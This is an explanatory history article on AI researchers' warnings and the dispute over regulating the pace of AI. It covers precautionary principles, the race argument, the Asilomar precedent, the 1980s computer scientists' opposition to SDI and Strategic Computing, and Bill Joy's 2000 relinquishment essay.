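# AI researchers' warnings and the dispute over regulating the pace of AI, 1980s to 2026

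## The two sides of the dispute and the ideas they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that requires thought when people do it, such as translating a text, recognising a face or proving a theorem. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the name for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, according to Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024). Since the early 1980s, leading AI researchers have repeatedly asked governments, employers and one another to slow the development of AI, regulate it, or avoid some uses of it. Equally prominent colleagues have answered that the fears are premature, that rules would do more harm than good, or that restraint would let a less careful rival take the lead. The first of these disputes concerned an American military programme of 1983. One of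 the latest began with a 2026 petition by employees of companies that make frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Individual warnings date back to the 1940s. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), publicly refused in 1947 to send one of his papers to a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company. In 1960 he warned in the journal *Science* that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in, so they should make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want. The British statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, which would design still better ones. AI researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention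 people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was disturbed that people confided in ELIZA, a simple conversation program he had written in the 1960s. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that some work, such as a judge's, should stay with people however well a computer might do it.

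### Two default rules

When there is little evidence about a new technology, someone has to bear the burden of proof. In 1998, scientists, lawyers, officials, trade unionists and environmental campaigners met at Wingspread, in Racine, Wisconsin, and argued that it should fall on whoever wants to go ahead. In the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, they wrote that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, precautions should follow "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They also called for an open and democratic process that includes the affected parties and considers "no action" among the alternatives.

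Governments had accepted a milder version of the precautionary approach in the Rio Declaration of 1992. It applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. In the AI dispute, the precautionary approach mostly means restricting an activity that could cause grave or irreversible harm before anyone has proved it harmful.

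The best-known statement of the opposite default is *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014), a book from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Thierer asked whether the makers of new technologies must "seek the blessing of public officials" before they develop and release them. He answered that experiments should go ahead by default, that society can deal with problems as they appear, and that anyone who wants a restriction must first make a compelling case that the technology will cause serious harm. He drew on the history of the internet, where American rules barred commercial use until 1989. Nobody at the time could see what was lost, because the businesses those rules prevented did not exist. Thierer preferred remedies that apply after the event or work from the bottom up, such as the courts, education, social pressure and voluntary codes.

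Thierer described his opponents' rule more harshly than they did. He said precaution means holding back an innovation until its developers prove that it will not harm anyone, or even cultural norms and traditions, whereas the Wingspread group wrote only of harm to health and the environment. He also conceded that American law sometimes restricts a technology in advance, when the potential harm is extreme and directly threatens people's physical well-being, though he called such cases extremely rare. Researchers who warn of catastrophe from AI are in effect arguing that AI is one of these cases.

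The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A regulator who demands long trials protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who will die without them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The expense of a rule can also do harm. By some disputed estimates, spending $200 million on regulation causes up to thirty deaths, because poorer people are less healthy. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one risk at a time and feel losses more keenly than missed gains.

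He did not object to weak versions of the precautionary principle, like the Rio text. His argument also helps Thierer's side less than it may seem to, because leaving a technology alone carries risk too.

Sunstein returned to the question with AI in mind in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), which considers cases where people can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. One possible rule for such cases is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose the first option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and the second's from −6 to 15. Maximin favors the first. That is sensible if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but makes little sense if that difference is trivial and the extra five points of possible gain are worth a great deal. So even without probabilities, a regulator can ask how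 much worse the worst case is than the other bad ones, and what people give up by avoiding it.

An article in the legal magazine Lawfare argues that AI is a prime case for maximin, because regulation could reduce a catastrophic risk that nobody can yet quantify. Sunstein is more hesitant, because ruling out AI's worst cases would also forfeit "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Much of the disagreement between researchers is about how large the risk and the gains are. Those who think extinction is possible consider almost any delay a small sacrifice, while those who think it fanciful emphasize the cures and economic growth that a delay would postpone.

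### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why waiting for better evidence often fails. In a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he says that people can still change a technology early in its life, but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, control "has become costly and slow".

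Effort alone cannot remove the ignorance at the early stage. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a young technology is still changing, and that many of its effects appear only once people have built it into products, used it at scale and arranged other things around it. In AI, a clear example of the later stage is open weights, the release of a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or alter the model. Once others have copied the file, the developer cannot take it back.

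Both sides can quote Collingridge, one to argue that society must act early, while acting is still easy, and the other to argue that early rules are guesses. His own remedies favour neither side. He wanted decisions that people can correct later, which meant keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and choosing designs that still work after a mistake. Applied to AI, this counts against both relying on a single system that is too important to switch off and passing a rule that no legislature can revise.

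### The race argument

A laboratory's leaders may be convinced that slowing down would be safer and still refuse to do it, arguing that whoever slows alone loses the lead to someone less careful. The table illustrates this race argument with two labs that each choose whether to slow down for safety work or to race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
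|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The numbers are only illustrative. A lab that races alone takes the market (4), while the lab that held back loses its position and is still exposed to the dangers of its rival's rushed product (1). If both race, neither gains a lead and both face those dangers (2).

If Lab B slows, Lab A gets 3 points by slowing and 4 by racing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing gives A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither lab is reckless or greedy.

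Verification helps if the game is repeated. Suppose the labs receive these payoffs every month, and each values next month's payoff at a fraction *d* of this month's. They agree to slow down, and each promises to race permanently if it catches the other cheating. If detection takes *k* months, a lab that cheats earns 4 a month for *k* months and 2 a month after that, which is worth the same as a steady 4 − 2*d*^*k* a month. A lab that keeps the agreement earns 3 a month, so the agreement holds as long as *d*^*k* is at least one half. If *d* is 0.9, the agreement survives a detection lag of six months (0.53) but not seven (0.48). Inspectors who can quickly see what a lab is training therefore make the agreement stable without punishing anyone. The calculation fails if a lead of a few months would decide the race permanently, because the cheated lab could no longer respond. People who expect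 rapid recursive self-improvement fear this outcome.

An outside rule changes the payoffs. If a regulator fines a lab 2 points for racing, racing alone yields 2 instead of 4 and racing together yields 0 instead of 2, so slowing is the better choice whatever the other lab does. Any fine above 1 point has the same effect, but the rule has to cover both labs. If only A is liable, A slows and B races, leaving A with 1 and B with 4. Opponents of national rules predict this outcome when the rival is abroad.

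One can also dispute the payoff of 4 for racing alone. The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter for a six-month pause, argues in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that "nobody 'wins'" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for others to catch up. If the payoff is 2 instead, slowing becomes the best reply to a lab that slows, though racing remains the best reply to a lab that races. To choose slowing, each lab then needs only good reason to believe the other will slow too. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a lab gains by racing alone.

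### The recombinant DNA precedent

When critics ask whether scientists have ever paused anything, the Future of Life Institute points to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AI researchers held a conference of their own there in 2017, and the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says the location was no coincidence.

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy the result. They usually used *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. The biochemist Paul Berg held back his own experiments with genes from a tumour virus after a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected that laboratory workers might be at risk. On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues,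 1974). They asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link the DNA of animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself. They asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plan to join animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency for medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

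The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the pause in recombinant DNA research, but all complied. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar with lawyers and 16 journalists and agreed, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines. The participants wanted containment to be part of an experiment's design and to match the estimated risk as closely as possible, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*.

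The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in July 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks and a shower on the way out. A second scale graded the bacteria, and its middle level required a weakened strain of which about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws but passed none. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal. The NIH had written the guidelines so that it could amend them in light of such experience.

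This worked for several reasons. Only a few laboratories had the technique. The NIH funded the vast majority of the projects, and its power to withdraw that money served the same purpose as the fine in the payoff table. The list of deferred experiments was short and precise enough for a biologist to tell whether a planned experiment was on it. The halt also lasted only seven months, from the letter to the meeting.

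Frontier AI shares the first feature, since few companies can afford to train the largest models. It lacks the second, because those companies rely on private capital and revenue. It has the third only in part, because a developer cannot list in advance everything a new model will be able to do. The precedent also does not settle who was right about precaution. Someone who shares Thierer's view can say that the biologists stopped work over a danger that proved minimal. Berg later judged that early caution may have contributed much to the technology's success, and the National Library of Medicine adds that it calmed the public while causing only a short delay. The biologists never had to maintain their moratorium when a danger proved real, or against companies with a lot of money at stake.

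### What the researchers ask for

The mildest request is for study, such as a panel, a research budget or a report. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, convened such a panel in 2009. Refusing to take part is an individual decision, as it was for Wiener. A researcher can turn down military money or leave an employer without anyone's agreement, but because that decision binds no one else, a rival can take the researcher's place.

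Disclosure rules require developers to publish safety plans, test results or accident reports, but leave them to decide whether to build. Licensing or compulsory testing takes away part of that decision, because a developer must satisfy someone else before release. This comes closest to the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement. Lawmakers must also define which systems a rule covers, and some use a compute threshold, which applies the rule according to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sunstein suggested matching the measure to the strength of the evidence of harm, with research where it is weak, disclosure where it is stronger, and controls where it is stronger still.

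A pause, or moratorium, stops an activity for a fixed time or until its participants meet stated conditions. Pacing limits how fast the most capable systems advance, without necessarily stopping their development. Both are vulnerable to the race argument because they do little unless the other laboratories join.

A ban has no end date, and the people who ask for one usually want states to enforce it. Biology also has a model for this in the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments that came into force on 26 March 1975. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) compare it with the Asilomar meeting, which was held a month earlier and organised by individual scientists.

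## Computer scientists against military AI and missile defence, 1981 to 1991

In 1983 the United States government began two military research programmes with similar names. On 23 March President Ronald Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics and newspapers called "Star Wars". He asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, would find Soviet missiles and destroy them in flight. Computers would have to run the battle, because it would move too fast for people. A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, managed the work.

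The Strategic Computing Initiative (SCI), run by the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), was much smaller, and its subject was AI itself. DARPA's plan, *Strategic Computing* (28 October 1983), proposed much faster computers and programs that could see, understand speech and reason. The Army would get a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to help overloaded crews, and the Navy a battle management system that would forecast events and suggest what a carrier group should do. DARPA planned to spend $600 million in the first five years. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) puts the eventual cost at about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, and that of SDI at $22 billion over eight years.

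Commercial rivalry also played a part in SCI. In 1981, Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a national effort to build intelligent computers. Rosenberg (1988) treated SCI as an American response in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* reproduces a passage in which DARPA's planners promised that the consumer electronics industry would turn the results into products for the home.

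### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Organised opposition began before either programme. In 1981 Severo Ornstein, who had worked on an air defence system early in his career, and other researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) started a mailing list for colleagues worried about nuclear war. People who wanted to avoid applying for DARPA money often chose to work at PARC, and its managers neither supported the group nor threatened it. Researchers from Stanford and nearby firms joined, and in the summer of 1982 the group settled on the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). It registered as a non-profit in early 1983, under guidelines that allowed it to educate the public but not to lobby for particular laws.

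CPSR modelled itself on Physicians for Social Responsibility, an association of doctors who opposed nuclear war. Its members disagreed about what computer scientists could add. Lucy Suchman, one of the founders, often led discussions of whether to argue that the weapons were wrong or that they would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted CPSR to concentrate on the limits of computers. That focus gave the group an authority it would not have had on purely moral questions, but it also made much of its case depend on the state of the technology, so a machine that worked would answer the objection.

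Much of the profession kept its distance. The organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities in a field funded largely by the military. In 1984 some computer scientists issued a public statement about the reliability of computers and their duty to the people who depend on them. Kennedy (2025) writes in *The Boundaries of Responsibility* that they rejected calls to speak out against military uses.

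### The argument against automated decisions

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published a critique of SCI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. In 1985 the magazine *Computers and People* reprinted a version they had written for the *Communications of the ACM*, the journal of the main American computing society. They opposed the plan to let computers make critical decisions in war, but they accepted that AI was an important technology and did not object to military projects as such.

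They began with DARPA's own reasoning. Battles were getting too fast for commanders to manage without computers. Battles were also getting harder to predict, and existing computers were too rigid to handle surprises as people could. DARPA concluded that the forces needed machines that could reason about situations nobody had anticipated. Its planners cited defence against nuclear missiles as an extreme case, in which they expected "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

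The critics replied that any computer system, with or without AI, responds properly only to a limited range of situations. American missile warning systems regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise set off one and a flock of geese another. A third occurred when a failing chip put random numbers into a message giving the number of incoming missiles, and a fourth when an operator loaded a training tape onto the wrong drive. People with judgement and common sense caught these errors because they had time to do so.

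To take over that job, a machine would need common sense, and Ornstein, Smith and Suchman doubted that programmers could supply it. Someone giving a friend directions does not list every fallen tree or flat tire that might get in the way, because the friend will draw on a lifetime of experience to deal with them. Nobody can predict which parts of that experience will matter, so nobody can write it all down as rules. The expert systems of the day, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, had less common sense than a small child. War would keep producing situations their rules did not cover, and the systems would then react in unintended ways. The three therefore opposed using AI for decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

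They supported this with an exchange from an April 1984 Senate hearing. Officials conceded that a laser system for hitting Soviet missiles just after launch might have to fire on a computer's decision. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president himself made a mistake. Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden told Cooper he did not want him running the programme.

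The argument is strong against a machine that acts alone but weaker against the pilot's associate and the Navy system, which would mostly advise people who could ignore them. Even so, a crew under pressure may follow advice it has no time to check. CPSR feared that officers would trust machines that were far less capable than they looked, whereas the fear I. J. Good had raised in 1965 was about machines more capable than people.

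### Support for Strategic Computing

Another PARC researcher, Mark Stefik, judged the programme differently. In *Strategic computing at DARPA* (1985) he described it as ambitious, perhaps overscheduled and troubled by problems of definition, but "basically sound". Finn and DuPont found broad support for it among computer scientists, who saw a chance to shape their field's research for generations, the same influence that CPSR feared. *Computing, research, and war* points out that military agencies had paid for most American AI research since about 1960 but had not tied it to specific products until the 1980s. A researcher who turned the money down gave up the field's main source of income, which was growing. DARPA's budget for SCI rose from $50 million to $95 million in fiscal year 1985, according to Schwartz, a reporter in Washington.

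John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, took a different view of professional responsibility. In August 1984 he wrote notes titled *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (McCarthy, 1984), proposing an organisation with that name, which the Palo Alto group had adopted two years earlier. His version would look for ways computers could improve society and argue for them. He thought public bodies and universities were especially likely to miss such chances, because they faced no competition or risk of bankruptcy. In December he added the example of a database that would expose people practising medicine or law with forged degrees. The notes do not defend military AI. They argue that a profession which only warns neglects half its duty, since people also lose something when nobody builds a useful system. Thierer later made a similar point about the businesses that internet rules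 had prevented.

### Parnas resigns

David Parnas of the University of Victoria made the best-known objection to SDI. He had worked on weapons for years, including software for the Navy's A-7 attack aircraft, and told The New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general. In May 1985 the SDI office asked him to join a panel on battle management computing that paid $1,000 a day, as Parnas recalled in *SDI* (1988). He resigned on 28 June. He was the first scientist hired by the office who was known to have quit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*.

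Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter and published them in full in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). The first explains why software is less reliable than most engineering products. Continuous functions describe a bridge or an amplifier, so a small change in the load causes only a small change in the response. Engineers can rule out surprises by keeping the parts within their normal range. A program moves between separate states, and a tiny change in its input can put it in an entirely different one. Computer chips also have enormous numbers of states, but they consist of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely, while software lacks this repetition.

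Nobody can test every case, because the number of combinations grows too fast. If a program's behaviour depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations. A computer that checks a million a second would need about 13 days to try them all. With 80 conditions, it would need about 38 billion years.

Programmers normally live with this by trial and error. They release a program, watch it fail and repair it. Parnas noted that the Navy flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. He argued that SDI ruled this method out:

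- The program would have to track missiles and tell warheads from decoys, but the designers could not know what either would look like. The enemy could change them on the day of battle.
- Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would be too short for repairs.
- Sensors, weapons and communication links would fail under attack. Methods for surviving such failures work when the failures are predictable and independent and the system has capacity to spare, and none of this would be true.
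- The program had to meet strict deadlines, but nobody could work out the heaviest load in advance.

Parnas did not expect new techniques to help. He distinguished between AI as a set of hard problems, where he had seen outstanding work, and AI as a method of copying experts' rules of thumb, which he considered dangerous. The rules turned out to be inconsistent and incomplete, and developers patched each failure with another rule until nobody understood the program. He also doubted that any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. Mathematical proofs of correctness had so far covered only programs of well under 500 lines. Such a proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and SDI had no specification anyone could trust.

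He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". A shield might work perfectly the first time, but a president could not safely give up the country's own nuclear missiles without good reason to think it would.

### The defence of missile-defence software

Within weeks, McCarthy (1985) took up the software question in a letter dated 31 July, accusing the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help a political cause. A Pentagon study had estimated that SDI would need 6 to 10 million instructions. McCarthy replied that the telephone company AT&T already ran a switching program of 50 million lines, with 14,000 interconnections compared with an estimated 4,500 for SDI. He said the program had worked from the moment the company turned it on. He also argued that engineers could prove parts of a program correct and simulate battles harder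 than any real one. In *Statement on SDI*, another draft from August, McCarthy (1985) insisted that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines people can write.

He was right about that, though the telephone comparison is weaker than it seems. In *Computing for SDI*, an earlier draft from the end of July, McCarthy (1985) had put the AT&T program at about 10 million instructions rather than 50 million lines. More importantly, AT&T's engineers knew what a telephone call looked like, and no enemy was changing the calls to defeat their program.

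McCarthy's better argument was that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack. Suppose the Soviet Union fired 10,000 warheads and the shield stopped 90% of them. The remaining 1,000 would still destroy the country, and even a shield that stopped 99% would let through 100. But Soviet planners could not tell which targets would survive, and that might discourage them from striking first. The same system could therefore help deter an attack yet fail at the purpose Reagan had announced, and the two camps were often judging it against different goals. McCarthy (1987) later added, in a letter to the *Stanford Daily*, that any bugs left after thorough testing were unlikely to show up in a single attack. That would be reasonable if the tests resembled the attack, but Parnas argued that they could not.

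CPSR's Boston chapter brought the two sides together at MIT in 1985. According to Bowyer's summary of the recording in *Video Review*, Parnas argued that SDI would weaken the United States, and Joseph Weizenbaum that nobody can write software for a system whose specification cannot be known in advance. Charles Seitz, an inventor of parallel computers who sat on the panel Parnas had left, answered that feasibility depends heavily on how the designers organise the system, and he outlined a hierarchical design. Danny Cohen, the other defender, disputed several of Parnas's points and suggested that the software's size might even become an advantage. If a hierarchical design lets local groups of weapons operate largely on their own, each group needs a smaller program, and one failure does less damage. This answers the objection about size but not Weizenbaum's, because programmers still would not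 know what the decoys will look like.

The panel itself accepted part of the critics' argument. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with its members in August 1985, reported their views in a newsletter edited by Neumann (1985), *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. They agreed that nobody could produce the software in the Pentagon's original study with existing techniques, and that AI, automatic programming and proofs together would not change this. They were not yet convinced that a different design would also fail. Six months later the SDI office endorsed a more confident report from its advisers, the Eastport Study Group. *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) concluded that battle management software was within reach.

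Martin Moore, a programmer, raised a practical objection in the same newsletter. He had written most of the central software that destroys stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. Nobody could test that system fully without blowing up a rocket, but he considered its risk acceptably low. He agreed that SDI might be too dangerous to build, but he expected that some system would eventually get life-and-death authority over the planet, and that if the best engineers refused to work on it, worse ones would take their place.

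### The pledge to refuse SDI money

In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois helped start a petition whose signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They feared that respected universities would lend the programme legitimacy and help it win money from Congress, according to the text kept by the American Physical Society. Physics Today reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. The signers included the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson and Steven Weinberg. One organiser, John Kogut, said that 57% of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed. He later counted nearly 7,000 signers in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, where he argued that SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering "only imaginary protection".

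Pentagon officials played down the boycott. James Ionson, the SDI office's chief scientist, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* that most signers worked in fields unrelated to SDI, which is hard to accept for a programme built around lasers and particle beams. A colleague answered more convincingly that universities had sent in 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of 1986, and the office could fund only 10% of them. The money that boycotting scientists refused therefore went to others, though the quality of the work may have suffered.

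Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep worry about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restraining university research or pressing colleagues to join the boycott. The signers also hoped to influence Congress, which regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested in those years. But Congress was also considering budget deficits and arms control, and nobody can say how much the pledge contributed to the lower funding.

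### How the programmes ended and which claims held up

The United States never built Reagan's missile shield. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and shifted its focus to shorter-range missiles. Critics of the shield can cite a 1986 poll of 549 American physicists, in which 67% thought it very unlikely that SDI could defend the whole population and 62% thought it very likely that Soviet countermeasures would defeat it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986). The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, had commissioned the poll. Others can point to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed the main reason for spending so much. The weapons that the software was meant to control were never ready, so software did not decide the outcome.

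SCI ended more quietly. DARPA's test vehicle learned to follow roads near Denver, but the agency ended the project in the late 1980s, and funding moved from AI towards faster computers. One explanation is that AI did not achieve what had been promised. Another is that DARPA's managers never expected the military applications to succeed in full and included them to satisfy generals and Congress, expecting the lasting benefit to be better computers and trained researchers. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the programme, gives no plain verdict, and its reviewer, in "Computer technology" in *Issues in Science and Technology*, finished it unsure what to make of SCI.

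Nobody has directly tested Parnas's main claim, because nobody built the system, but an accident at AT&T supports it. On 15 January 1990, a mistake in a recent update to the company's long-distance software made one switch reset itself. The messages the switch sent as it recovered made its neighbours reset too, and the fault spread through the network for about nine hours. AT&T had tested the update and used it for a month. Parnas had warned of this kind of error, which comes from the interaction of parts that each seem to work. The operators of a missile shield would not have the time that AT&T's engineers had to find the cause and fix it.

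He was also largely right about rule-based AI, which most researchers have since abandoned for systems that learn from data. His remarks on proofs are more dated. By 2009 researchers had a computer-checked proof for an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, and the size limit has risen much further since. A proof still shows only that a program meets its specification, so it does not catch errors in the specification itself.

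Ornstein, Smith and Suchman cited automatic translation as an unfulfilled promise of AI, but it has since been fulfilled. They were right that nobody would manage to write common sense down as rules, but they did not foresee that machines could learn much of it from examples. Their warning about unanticipated situations still applies, since far more capable systems also fail in ways their makers did not expect. Campaigners against autonomous weapons took up related arguments after 2015. In November 2024 Biden, by then president, agreed with China's leader Xi Jinping that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

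### CPSR turns to civil liberties

CPSR was at its largest in 1988–89, as the Cold War was ending, with 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. Then foundation grants dried up and the threat that had brought people together receded. Membership fell to 2,100 by 1991 and 1,800 by 1995. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that defended free speech and privacy online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties, which probably saved it from financial collapse.

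The group had already had perhaps its clearest success in that area. In 1988 it criticised a plan by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to add a feature to its national crime database for tracking people's movements, including people not charged with a crime. The FBI dropped the feature, and CPSR's president, Eric Roberts, later wrote that the group had received public credit for the decision. Unlike missile defence, the proposal was specific, a single agency could withdraw it, and no foreign rival stood to gain if it did.

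Some founders thought the new direction was a mistake. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and former CPSR president, complained in 1991 that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work, using legal and social arguments rather than technical ones. Ornstein agreed that CPSR's expertise did not qualify it to comment on most of these problems. In 1994 CPSR helped launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which carried on the privacy work under CPSR's former Washington director, Marc Rotenberg. CPSR continued with a dwindling membership until 2013.

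## From reassurance to concern: the field examines itself, 2000 to 2017

The computer scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1980s thought computers were too unreliable for the job. In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had the opposite worry, that future machines would work too well. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) asked researchers to give up some lines of work because success might end the human species. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he had written much of a widely used version of the Unix operating system and helped create the programming language Java.

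### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy became uneasy in 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. In one of his books, Kurzweil quoted a passage from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. In the passage, people leave more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is so complicated that nobody can run it without them and switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy thought the reasoning had some merit despite its author.

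He was worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building devices from individual molecules). He argued that a bomb explodes only once, but an engineered microbe, molecular machine or robot that copies itself could spread from a single accident. If every copy made one more each day, one would become more than a billion in 30 days. Nuclear weapons also required rare materials and large plants, whereas a small group might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies. And because companies were developing these technologies for profit, governments could not confine them to secret laboratories.

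Joy rejected building defences because a molecular "immune system" for the planet might attack the living things it was meant to protect, and he doubted that anyone could finish such shields in time. He saw only one realistic choice, "relinquishment", which meant restricting the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which are hard to create but easy to copy. Inspectors would have to check companies as well as governments, and scientists would need an ethical oath and the courage to report violations.

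Biological weapons are a weaker precedent than Joy suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against them and then ran a large secret programme. Joy recognised that inspection gets harder the more the forbidden work resembles permitted work. He also named three fields without specifying which parts were too dangerous to pursue, whereas the biologists of 1974 had named two types of experiment that researchers should stop.

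His forecasts have a mixed record. He thought machines that assemble products molecule by molecule were quite likely within 20 years, and nobody has built one. He expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by 2030, which looks far less fanciful now than it did then. But he considered programs that copy themselves within computer networks a nuisance that could, at worst, disable the network. People who fear today's AI worry mainly about software.

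### Two replies to Joy

John Seely Brown directed Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where CPSR had begun. Within weeks, Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, accused Joy of tunnel vision, of seeing technology rushing towards society but none of the forces that might slow it. Forecasters in the 1950s had promised a small nuclear plant in every home, but protests, accidents, regulation and treaties then slowed the industry to a crawl. A longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), added that as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, whereas about 100 were running. Genetically modified crops, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s, had since met boycotts and legal challenges.

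Brown and Duguid considered the refusal of individual scientists a weak remedy for so large a threat, and looked instead to governments, courts, social movements and markets. Their examples give some reason to expect that society will impose limits, but in those cases it did so only because somebody raised the alarm and others acted on it. They acknowledged this, crediting Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells with helping to prevent the disasters the two men had predicted. They based their view of robots on the technology of the time, writing that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language and common sense of a five-year-old. That was a fair description in 2000, but advances in machine learning have since made most of it out of date.

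Kurzweil (2000) replied in October with *Promise and Peril*. He shared Joy's fears and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he objected to Joy's remedy. He argued that giving up biotechnology would mean telling cancer patients that nobody was working on new treatments. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because many industries were making things smaller for their own reasons. A ban would drive the work underground, to less responsible people. He also made a version of the race argument, that whoever gave up a technology in a competitive world would commit "economic suicide".

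Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. One proposed guideline would have barred researchers from building machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. Another would have required each machine to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. Like the biologists' list of 1974, these rules were specific enough for a researcher to tell whether a project broke them.

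Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses because he estimated that their damage was less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks. But defenders often learn to stop a virus by studying its first victims, which is little help if the first outbreak is catastrophic. Kurzweil answered that people would respond far more intensely to anything lethal.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

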